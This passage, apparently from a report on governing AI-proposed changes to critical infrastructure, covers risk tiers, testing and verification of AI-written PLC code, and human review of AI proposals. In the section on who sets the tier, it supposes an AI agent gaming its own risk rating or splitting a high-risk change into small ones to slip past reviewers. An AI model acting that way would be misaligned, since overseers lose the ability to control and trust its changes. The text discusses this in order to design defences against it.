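The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies a similar idea to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. Before launching one, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes this as an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, impact and type of decision. The total score determines the system's impact level.

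| Level | Likely impact | How reversible | Who can make the final decision | Approval for the system to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software alone | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

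"None" means the directive requires no special approval. An assistant deputy minister, or another person the deputy head names, is still responsible for the assessment. At level II and above, the department must also consult at least one outside expert or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. If it chooses consultation at level IV, it must consult at least two experts.

Canada's directive would apply to the benefits rule, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The directive counts rules-based software as an automated decision system, so it would apply even though the AI only drafted the rule. A payment stop that could cost someone a home probably belongs at level III or above, where a person must make the final decision. The rule could not run as drafted because it stops payments automatically. The other three examples fall outside the directive because they are not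 decisions about clients.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns each level a range of percentage scores. This is less strict than a worst-score rule, because mild answers can offset a grave one unless the grave one carries enough weight. However, a department cannot lower its level just by carrying out the measures that the directive requires at that level. An operator should copy that feature, because otherwise a requester could avoid an approver by promising extra monitoring that the approver would have asked for anyway.

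The directive also sorts whole systems rather than the individual changes an operator has to sort. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a significant modification calls for a new and updated assessment, so whether a change triggers one depends largely on what the department regards as significant. The levels above come from the text that replaced the April 2023 version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* sought feedback on further changes to the directive, so departments should confirm the current approval levels.

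### The American rule for changes to nuclear plants

For physical plant, the most developed model is 10 CFR 50.59, a section of the US federal regulations. It separates the changes that a nuclear plant's operator can make alone from those that need prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator starts by comparing a proposed modification with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers have analysed. The modification counts as a change only if it affects a safety-relevant design function, the way staff control that function or the analysis behind it. Other modifications are left out, much as annoyances stay in tier 1 here.

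Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a continuously updated online version of the rule, the operator must get its licence amended first if a change would do any of the following:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an already analysed accident occurs
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident
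4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The operator also needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence. A single "yes" is enough to require an amendment, even if the other seven answers are "no".

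Two of these conditions would be useful well beyond nuclear plants. A waterworks that adopted the seventh would send any new chlorine limit for outside approval, even if the AI had a year of convincing readings, because the limit is itself a protection. The eighth stops people from making a change look safer by altering how they measure safety. An operator of an AI tool needs the same protection for the tool's tests and scoring rules.

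The operator applies the eight conditions itself. If it decides that a change needs no amendment, it must record why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so a wrongly classified change could be in use for two years before the regulator reads about it. Operators also have a strong incentive to avoid an amendment, because under new procedural rules contested amendments will generally follow a track that usually has a 12-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). When an operator does request an amendment, the regulations, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, commit the NRC to being "particularly sensitive" to requests that involve irreversible consequences.

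The phrase "more than minimal" is open to interpretation, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use calculated risk to decide what counts. Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the limits. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year (one in two million) to the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, and the plant's total would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). The limits for a large early release of radioactive material would be ten times tighter. The plant would also have to keep adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

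The limit on the total is essential for the same reason as an overall limit on the chlorine dose. Two hundred changes that each added one in two million would together add one in 10,000. The committee supported the proposal at a high level but warned that it raises questions about the quality of the risk models and their uncertainties. The NRC's chairman said he aimed to have the commission review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

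Nuclear operators can attempt such calculations because they have decades of experience with risk assessment. A city that installed an AI traffic tool last spring has no comparable experience, so the four questions cover what happens if a change goes wrong and leave out how likely that is.

### The Rogers outage

Lowering a risk rating because earlier changes succeeded can exempt later changes from checks, as happened at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, in July 2022. Rogers was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review by Xona Partners for the Canadian telecoms regulator, reports that Rogers rated the first change "High" risk, later ones "Medium" and the sixth phase "Low", because its algorithm gave credit for earlier successful phases. A "Low" rating meant that staff did not need laboratory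 tests, extra scrutiny or higher approval.

In that phase, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter on the routers that pass traffic to the core. Without the filter, routing information flooded the core routers, which had no overload limit and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call 911. Rogers did not restore its services until the next morning.

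Customers noticed the fault immediately, but engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. At first they could not reach the failed routers' error logs, because their repair network depended on the one that had failed. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to tell which to reverse. An estimate of how long a change takes to reverse therefore has to include the time to identify it as the cause, possibly without the usual tools.

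Xona Partners concluded that the low rating went against industry practice, which calls for high scrutiny and laboratory tests for changes to this kind of filter. On the four questions, the change would have scored 4 for harm, because people could die if they cannot call an ambulance, and 4 for reach, regardless of the five earlier successes.

They were also weak evidence that the sixth phase would work, because it involved a different change. Even five successes in a row with the same change are weaker evidence than they seem. If each attempt had a 45% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

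Past success does not lower a change's risk tier. It can help an operator decide whether to grant a standing permission, and a timed rehearsal can justify a better score for reversal. But each step of a long project needs its own scores, based on what that step could do. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), Rogers later replaced its risk algorithm and expanded its laboratory testing, and the regulator accepted that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

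### Who sets the tier

Rogers let an algorithm set the risk rating, and because the rating was low, the change bypassed the reviewers who might have questioned it. An AI system that rates its own proposals would create the same problem. If it has misunderstood the change, it will probably misjudge the risk in the same way. An agent built to complete a task may also rate its change as low risk because that is the quickest way to finish. This would be a version of what ASD calls specification gaming, in which an agent meets its objective through a shortcut that its user did not intend.

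The AI that proposes a change must therefore not set the change's risk tier. It can supply facts, such as which servers a rule affects, but a person outside the requesting team should answer the four questions and sign the result. Separate software can raise a tier automatically, for example when a draft would alter a safety setting, but only a named person should be able to lower one, and that person should give written reasons.

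Some changes should start in tier 3 or above whatever the first estimate, including changes to safety limits, alarms, filters that protect a whole network, the AI's own access rights and the scoring rules. The assessor should also score related drafts together, because an AI system can easily split one tier 4 change into ten small ones that would each pass as tier 2.

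## Testing a proposed change before approval

Approvers seldom watch the tests required for a change's tier. They read the change file instead, so even a conscientious approver can approve a dangerous change if the file is weak or one-sided. An AI-assisted change needs a fuller file than usual because the person requesting it may not have written any of the change.

### What goes into the change file

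| Part | Contents | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | The old and new versions side by side, with a digital fingerprint of the new one | Whoever drafted it, including an AI tool |
| Reason | The problem, the data behind it and the alternatives, including doing nothing | The requester, in their own words |
| Origin | The AI system and version, the request it received, the data it could see and any later edits by people | The requester, from the tool's logs |
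| Tier | The four scores, with reasons | The assessor from outside the requesting team |
| Expected effects | Figures that staff can check after release, and who might lose out | A specialist in the system, such as a process engineer |
| Tests | The plan and every result, including failures and tests that gave no answer | A tester who did not draft the change |
| Way back | The rollback steps, the time they took in rehearsal and any harm they would not undo | The staff who would have to do it |
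| Objections | Any disagreement that is still open | The specialist who disagrees |

The file must contain the change itself as well as the typed request, because a language model can answer the same request differently next time. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the change. It differs if anyone alters a single character, so the approver can confirm that the version in the file is the one that passed. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, built a similar rule into a tool that writes PLC code. Any edit cancels every earlier test result, because even a small edit to a starting value can affect several checks. An operator could be less strict about a test that took a month, provided a named engineer, not the AI that made the edit, judges that the edit could not have affected the result and explains why in the file.

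The file should also include failed attempts, because otherwise the approver sees only the final pass. Suppose each faulty draft has an independent 10% chance of passing a test. If an AI tool keeps submitting drafts until one passes, and its first 20 are all faulty, the chance that one of them passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Tu and colleagues allow their tool at most two repairs for each failed check, and an operator should set a similar limit or at least ask for the number of attempts.

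The time allowed for a decision should start only when the file is complete. Otherwise a slow test uses up the approver's ten days.

### Why the AI's own explanation is not independent evidence

An AI system can explain a wrong change as fluently as a right one. Its explanation and the tests it writes can contain the same mistake as the change, so agreement among the three is weak evidence that the change is correct.

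*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI workflow that wrote a program for passing a workpiece to a receiver in a simulated factory, and also wrote the properties for checking that program. Both required a sensor to confirm that the receiver had the piece before the program released it, but the sensor could confirm this only after the release. The program could therefore never finish the job, yet it passed the AI's checks. The researchers found the fault because they also ran the program on a simulated plant whose rules did not come from the AI.

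It helps somewhat to separate writing the tests from writing the code. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests in a separate session before any code existed, then used the tests to choose among several drafts. Together with automatic repair of drafts that did not compile, this raised the share of programs that behaved correctly from 74.6% to 83.3%. About one in six programs was still wrong, and tests and code written by the same model in separate sessions can contain the same mistake about how a sensor works.

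The AI's explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If its case for more chlorine rests on low readings after 14 storms last year, an engineer can look up the readings for those days. At least one test in the file should take its expected results from a person or the plant itself.

### The test sequence for industrial control

The main official advice on AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. CISA states that the document imposes no requirements. Its advice on testing concerns AI systems that an operator brings into a plant, but it can naturally be extended to a single change that an AI has proposed.

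CISA tells operators to begin on equipment built for testing, move on to more realistic systems outside production, and enter production only after sufficient testing elsewhere. It does not define "sufficient", so the operator should write down what counts as a pass before the first test, because people who already have results and face a deadline tend to decide that the results are good enough.

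The following stages apply that order to the safer version of the chlorine change, in which the dose can exceed 1.5 milligrams per litre only when two independent sensors agree:

1. **Simulation.** Engineers run the new program against a software model of the plant. The model has to respond to the program, so that extra chlorine from the pump shows up in the simulated water. They can then make a sensor read too low in the middle of a storm, which nobody would try with real drinking water. CISA notes that rough models allow faster rounds of testing early on.
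2. **Virtual controller.** The program runs on a software copy of the PLC. CISA suggests this as a way to speed up tests that don't need to model physical effects, and it would suit a check that the lower limit comes back after a restart.
3. **Real hardware outside production.** The program runs on a real PLC on a workbench, with simulated signals in place of the sensors. This can catch errors such as entering 2.5 on a device that counts in hundredths and needs 250.
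4. **Running beside the live system.** The new program receives live readings and records the dose it would choose, while the old program controls the pumps. CISA does not list this as a stage of testing. But it does advise operators to push data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to it, and that arrangement would keep the new program away from the pumps. The weakness of this stage is that the water responds only to the old program's doses. A dry month would also tell the operator nothing about storms.
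5. **Limited production.** The new program controls one dosing line while staff watch it. This already changes the live system, so the approver has to authorise it, and wider release is a separate decision.

Testers need to record the program's outputs often enough at every stage. A PLC repeats its program in cycles called scans. Chen and colleagues worked out that, of 157 programs they knew to be faulty, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. A wrong output that lasts two scans may not matter to a slow chlorine pump, but it could start a machine while someone's hand is inside.

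CISA also advises operators to limit AI's direct control of a plant unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. When AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through their existing change management process. CISA adds that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. A waterworks that follows this advice would compare two chlorine readings with fixed logic in the PLC, which engineers can test completely, instead of asking a language model whether they agree.

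Every process that relies on AI needs a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Testers should switch the AI off and see whether the fallback works, preferably with the night-shift staff. They should repeat this test because CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. CISA also considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology (OT), so test results should carry more weight than the AI's explanations.

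### Testing the other three example changes

The same order works outside industrial plant, with different equipment. The benefits agency can run its new rule over last year's records and compare the result with what caseworkers learned when they wrote to claimants. If the rule would have stopped 10,000 payments, and caseworkers had found only 300 of those claimants ineligible, 97% of the suspensions would have been mistakes. Testers should add cases the records may lack, such as a claimant in hospital or one hiding from a violent partner. They should also mask names and addresses. CISA's warning against exposing production data in test environments applies equally to benefit claims.

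A successful nightly report proves only that the firewall rule lets the right server connect. Testers also have to try connecting from neighbouring addresses and confirm that the firewall blocks those attempts. An AI that derives its tests from the request "make the report work" could easily omit this second check.

A traffic simulation will show whether the new green times cause queues, but testers have to include slow pedestrians to check that they have time to cross. A person who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs 17.5 seconds to cross a 14-metre road, so a plan that allows 12 seconds fails even if traffic flows well.

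### Formal verification of AI-written PLC code

Formal verification covers every situation within a model of the program, including those that nobody thought to test. An engineer writes a requirement as a logical property, and a tool called a model checker searches for any state the program could reach that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead to it.

The safer chlorine change has a simple requirement: the dose must not exceed 1.5 unless the two sensors agree. The engineer first has to decide what "agree" means, say within 0.1 of each other. If *s1* and *s2* are the two readings, the property is:

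G (dose > 1.5 → |s1 − s2| ≤ 0.1)

G means "at the end of every scan", and the arrow means "implies". Suppose an AI tool drafts the program below, where `needed` is the dose the controller calculates and `limit` starts at 1.5.

```
IF ABS(s1 - s2) <= 0.1 THEN
    limit := 2.5;
END_IF;
dose := MIN(needed, limit);
```

The program looks right. A test that starts with the sensors already disagreeing will pass, because the limit is still 1.5. The model checker, however, finds this sequence:

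| Scan | s1 | s2 | needed | limit | dose | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Holds |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | Broken |

The `limit` variable keeps its value from one scan to the next, and no line in the program lowers it. Once the sensors have agreed, the higher limit is permanent, and a sensor that later reads too low can raise the dose to as much as 2.5. Adding `ELSE limit := 1.5;` before `END_IF;` fixes the fault. The checker then finds no violation, and an approver can see why. The limit is 2.5 only in a scan where the sensors agree, and the dose never exceeds the limit.

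If the readings run from 0 to 5 and the needed dose from 0 to 3, all in steps of 0.1, each scan has 51 × 51 × 31 × 2 = 161,262 possible combinations of inputs and starting limit. A computer can check them all, while a tester at a workbench might try a few dozen.

The proof shows only that the program satisfies the stated property. A program that never added any chlorine would also satisfy it, so the engineer needs another property that sets a minimum dose. The original property also holds when both sensors give the same false reading, even if the dose rises to 2.5. Mistakes in properties are also common. When PLC engineers audited a standard set of 117 test tasks for Tu and colleagues, they found defects in the checks for 43 of them.

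The tools cannot check some programs. A cautious waterworks might require the sensors to agree for five minutes before the limit rises, which takes a timer. In a separate exercise, Tu and colleagues found that their checker, PLCverif, gave no answer for any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) presents a successor to PLCverif, but an operator should test any such tool on its own programs with timers before relying on it. The tester should record a missing answer in the change file as a gap for other tests to fill, not as a pass.

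### How often AI-written control code works

Researchers have used these checkers to help AI write PLC code as well as to judge it. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) had a language model design and write a program, ran it through a syntax checker and a model checker, and returned the errors to the model, with optional human help. The success rate rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. However, the tests drew on a standard library that the models may have memorised.

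In *Agents4PLC* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues divided the work among AI agents that look up documents, plan, write, debug and validate. They objected that LLM4PLC verified only the design, and checked the finished code instead. *AutoPLC* (2024), which describes a competing system, reported that its developers could not reproduce the Agents4PLC results, because Liu and colleagues had not released the implementation details.

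Tu and colleagues have since corrected the faulty checks and compared all these systems on the 117 tasks, using seven newer models. The average pass rates were 30.2% for LLM4PLC, 62.4% for AutoPLC, 63.9% for Agents4PLC and 72.6% for their own SemaPLC. LLM4PLC's score may partly reflect the lack of human help. They counted a program as a pass if at least 80% of its properties held, so a program with five properties could break one of them, possibly the one that prevents an accident, and still pass. Most of the team work for Midea and KUKA, and KUKA uses SemaPLC in its own product, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

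Results from 2026 depend heavily on what counts as success:

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 117 small programs | At least 80% of the properties hold | 82.1% with the best model |
| Tu and colleagues, 65 programs inside existing projects | Outputs match those of a reference program | Average score of 65.4 out of 100 with the best model |
| Chen and colleagues, 301 programs | Every output matches a reference program after every scan | 83.3% with the best method |
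| Kim and colleagues, easy tasks | The simulated plant finishes the job in time | 84.0% with GPT-5.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, hard tasks | The simulated plant finishes the job in time | 24.5% with GPT-5.5 |

The hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment, as in most real factories. GPT-5.5's programs also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard cases that involved moving machinery. Extra verification steps did not reliably help. On those machinery tasks, the Agents4PLC workflow never succeeded, while the same model without it succeeded 22.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the workflows to their setup, and they have not compared their simulated plant with physical equipment, so the exact figures may not hold at a real site.

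Longer programs are also harder for models to get right. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write programs directly, 87% of the programs behaved correctly if the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49% did if it had more than 80. This is a good reason to ask for small changes and test each one, although the assessor still has to score related changes together.

A success rate of 82% is useful in a drafting tool but far too low for an unchecked program that controls a chlorine pump. Newer models will probably do better, but an average over other programs is weak evidence about the program under review, so the approver needs test results for that program.

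### What safety standards require of a modification

An operator of hazardous plant may also have to meet functional safety standards. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve closing when pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 covers process industries such as chemicals.

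Both standards require the operator to analyse how a modification affects safety and to authorise it before work starts. Engineers then go back to the earliest stage of the system's life that the modification affects, repeat the checks from there, update the documents and train the staff. A new value for a single safety setting counts as a modification.

Whether IEC 61511 applies to the chlorine limit depends on what the limit is for. The standard mainly covers dedicated safety systems, and a limit inside an ordinary control program may fall outside it. But if the waterworks' hazard analysis relies on the limit to prevent overdosing, raising the limit invalidates that part of the analysis, and an engineer has to redo it before anyone asks for approval.

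Standards bodies are still working out what to require of AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't impose requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The safer version of the green times fits the second case, because the signal controllers enforce the crossing times no matter which plan the AI loads.

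ISO/IEC is preparing a more demanding series, TS 22440. It registered a part on requirements in May 2024, and the comment period on a draft of the part with examples closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also covers the use of AI to verify safety functions, which would include AI-written tests.

In April 2026, the US agency NIST began work on a profile that will apply its general framework for managing AI risk to critical infrastructure. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) plan for the profile to cover rigorous testing, deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation, and invite operators to contribute. The two-page note does not yet contain tests that an operator could apply.

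### An assurance case for the chlorine limit

By this stage the file may hold dozens of test results, and the approver needs to know whether together they justify the change. An assurance case sets out the argument for the change as a main claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each. It should also state what would undermine each claim, so that the approver knows what to ask about.

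The main claim for the chlorine change might be: *with the new program, water leaving the works stays safe to drink after a storm, even if one sensor fails.*

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Storm water dosed at up to 2.5 milligrams per litre is safe to drink | A chemist's signed analysis and laboratory tests | All the samples came from one storm |
| The dose never exceeds 1.5 unless the sensors agree | Formal verification, repeated on a real PLC | Someone edited the program after the check |
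| The two sensors do not fail together | Different designs in different places, and their maintenance records | Both have read low at the same time |
| The water is still disinfected when the sensors disagree | A simulated storm with one faulty sensor | At 1.5, very dirty water does not get enough chlorine |
| Staff can restore the old program in time | A timed rehearsal | The rehearsal took place in the daytime with a full team |

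The main claim needs all five supporting claims, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for the failure of another. The claim about disinfection is easy to overlook. The lower limit protects people from too much chlorine, but after a storm it may leave too little to kill bacteria, and a simulation that tests only for overdosing would miss that. The waterworks might need to close its intake or call out an engineer whenever the sensors disagree in dirty water.

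The engineer who wants the change will usually write the assurance case, and is badly placed to find its weak points. Tier 3 already requires a check by a specialist from outside the team. That specialist should try to refute every row and record each attempt in the file. They should check the maintenance records especially carefully, because changes to the program can't make up for two sensors that fail together. If the records show that both sensors read low after the last storm, the head of operations should refuse the change, even though the program satisfies its property in every state.

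## How operators review an AI's proposal

A complete change file is not a safeguard if the approver only skims it. Reviewers are most useful when they know something the AI doesn't and have time to apply that knowledge. Staff already decide whether to accept an AI's recommended changes in two systems, one for traffic lights and one for a power grid. Both show what useful review requires in practice.

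### Green Light: traffic timings for city engineers

Green Light is a free service that suggests new timings for traffic lights. It uses driving data from Google Maps to infer a junction's existing timings, models how cars stop and start there, and looks for improvements, such as moving a few seconds of green from one road to another.

According to Google Research's *Green Light*, a city's engineers see each suggestion on a dashboard, along with the traffic trends that support it, and can accept or reject it. If they accept, they enter the new timing through the city's own system, which can take as little as five minutes. Two weeks later, the dashboard adds a report on the effects.

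Engineers sometimes reject or reverse changes suggested by Green Light, Google's AI tool for timing traffic lights. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*. Engineers in Manchester often ignored suggestions because they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential areas, while Green Light optimised only for fewer stops by private cars. The engineers knew the purpose of the old timings, so they could tell when a suggestion would defeat it.

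The most useful results come from Boston, which had retimed 114 junctions by May 2025 (date from Google, 2025). The city evaluated the changes with INRIX, a traffic analytics company. On average, newly retimed junctions had 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. The announcement mentions no comparison with junctions the city left alone. Since the programme targets congested junctions, some might have improved anyway.

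Google claims a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions. The claim is based on early data from coordinated junctions, and the emissions model treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. Scientific American reports that Google also chose test junctions without complications such as busy pedestrian crossings. A report on stopped cars would not show whether slow walkers still have time to cross.

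Changes that human engineers make to signal timing can also make traffic worse. A study listed by Google Research examined timing changes across 10 cities with more than 9,900 junctions and found that many of the changes increased delay. A city should therefore check the effects of every new timing, whoever proposed it.

About 20 cities now take part in Google's Green Light program. Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Google's suggestions there are advisory, and its software is not connected to the city's signals. Vancouver will not give Google its existing timing plans, so the city's engineers should first check whether the timings Google has inferred match the real ones.

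### GridOptions: switching plans for grid operators

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. When forecasts show that a line will be overloaded, TenneT's operators can sometimes reroute power by opening a busbar coupler, a switch that joins two sections of a substation. There are far too many combinations of switching actions across several substations and 24 hours for a person to work through, so TenneT built GridOptions to search them.

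*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that makes fast, approximate calculations for every configuration in scope and discards most of them. The software groups similar plans, keeps about 20 to 30 for the day, and recalculates those with the simulator that operators already use. The first version covered part of the 110-kilovolt grid, with nine controllable substations.

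GridOptions, which cannot operate switches itself, shows the operator a table of plans. For each plan, the table shows how heavily loaded the worst line would be each hour, both with everything working and after the loss of any one component, and how many substations staff would have to switch. One plan keeps every coupler closed, which operators prefer when it is safe. Operators can open the detailed figures behind any plan, then a drawing of the exact switches. They can also reject every plan and use another remedy, such as paying a power station to produce less.

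The developers, most of them TenneT staff, report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They acknowledge that forecasts contain errors and recommend checking plans afterwards against real grid data.

TenneT also tested how operators use the tool. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 for completing tasks, but only 69 for trust in AI. Usability scored 92 and reported workload was zero, but those two scores came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for their excellent results.

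None of the test cases contained a poor AI solution, so the score of 90 measures how well operators can use the tool, not whether they would catch a mistake. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switches because they already knew the plan. This saves time, but it would be dangerous if someone had altered the plan since the operator last looked, because the operator might miss the change.

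*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) reports observations of eight operators in a TenneT control room. The operators compared GridOptions' proposals with their own judgement and checked other systems before acting, because they would be responsible for the result. Under pressure, they sometimes watched only the most informative figure. Forecasts ran every one to three hours, so a plan could be out of date by the time someone reviewed it.

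*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, April 2026) describes GridOptions as in use but still limited to one-way advice. Operators cannot yet tell it to keep one substation as it is and search again. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos argue that showing evidence for and against several options prevents people from relying on AI too much or too little. This is plausible because choosing among plans takes more thought than clicking "accept", but a test would have to include faulty plans.

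A shortlist also leaves out any plan the software failed to find, so an operator can reject bad plans without learning that a better one existed. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every best trade-off within set limits. On one very congested day, it found plans that needed little switching and removed all the overloads in the approximate calculation. The evolutionary search tested against it, which was not GridOptions, missed those plans.

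### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make a reviewer approve a faulty proposal or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. Rest may relieve fatigue but not automation bias, which can affect even the first proposal of the day.

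The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software and asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approved 93% of requests in an earlier set of company data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

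A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably safe. If 3% of requests were dangerous, a careful reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, but so would someone who refused 3% at random. Someone therefore has to know in advance which requests are dangerous to tell good reviewing from bad.

In an Anthropic test reported by the software blog Hyrax, human testers and a classifier (a separate AI model that screens commands) judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

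| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 | 89.0% |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore explains part of the result, but even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. They may have trusted the agent too much or known too little to see the danger, and rest would not help with either problem.

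Anthropic used these figures to support making automatic review the default in its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. A fair comparison also needs the rates at which people and the classifier block harmless commands, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every danger. A tester clicking through commands also differs from an engineer who has read a full change file and will be held responsible for the water supply. The 13.6% figure probably does not apply to a waterworks, but attention very likely falls there too after dozens of requests.

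Claude Code users respond differently to a plan for a whole task than to individual requests, rejecting 39% of plans, according to Hyrax. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Even so, it is better to ask people for a few decisions that need thought than for hundreds that don't.

### How many proposals a team can review

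An operator can work out whether its staff have time to review properly before it turns on an AI tool. Suppose the tool produces 120 proposals a day and each takes 12 minutes to review:

120 × 12 = 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours of review a day.

Reviewing 120 proposals a day at 12 minutes each takes 24 hours. Reviewers also have meetings, incidents and other work. If each has five hours a day for reviews, the operator needs five reviewers, which leaves one spare hour a day. If one is ill, the other four can review only 100 proposals and the remaining 20 have to wait.

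With only two reviewers, the team has ten hours of review time a day, or five minutes per proposal. If they insist on 12 minutes each, they can review 50 a day and leave 70, so 350 proposals are waiting after a five-day week. Under the time limits suggested earlier, those proposals would start to lapse. The manager will be tempted to ask for faster reviews, since only that option has no immediate downside.

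Planning from an average review time can also underestimate the workload if a few proposals are much harder to review. If six of the 120 proposals are tier 3 changes that take two hours each, those six need 12 hours and the other 114 need 22.8. That makes 34.8 hours in total, so the team needs seven reviewers instead of five. The operator should time some real reviews, including slow ones, before relying on an estimate like this.

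Green Light and GridOptions both avoid this problem by keeping volume low. Boston's 114 junctions over about 13 months come to roughly two a week. In its first deployment, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of plans, which staff would update perhaps once a month after reviewing new ones with operators. This was partly to shorten computing time and partly because unfamiliar plans every day could overload the people who had to understand them.

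### Ways to improve a review

| Remedy | Helps most with | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second independent reviewer | Faults that one person overlooks | Twice the reviewing time | Both reviewers rely on the same AI explanation |
| A forecast before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | A few minutes of thought for each proposal | Nobody can forecast a long piece of code |
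| Required reasons | Skimming | Writing time | People paste stock phrases or let an AI write them |
| A limit on volume | Approval fatigue | Slower changes | Requesters bundle several changes into one |
| Planted faulty proposals | Not knowing whether reviews work | Writing the faults and keeping them out of live systems | Reviewers learn to recognise them |

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each catches 70% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. If they always miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict, and preferably have a different specialism. Giving all 120 proposals a second review would take ten reviewers a total of 48 hours a day, so most operators will have to reserve it for tiers 3 and 4.

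Writing **a forecast** before opening the AI's proposal makes the reviewer think about the problem before the AI's answer can influence them. A traffic engineer could write down the shortest safe crossing time and which road needs more green time, then open the proposal and explain any difference. GridOptions partly builds this in, because operators examine where the grid would be overloaded before they look at the plans for fixing it. Forecasts work well for numbers such as signal timings and chlorine limits. For a long program, the reviewer can forecast which parts should change and stop if the proposal edits any others.

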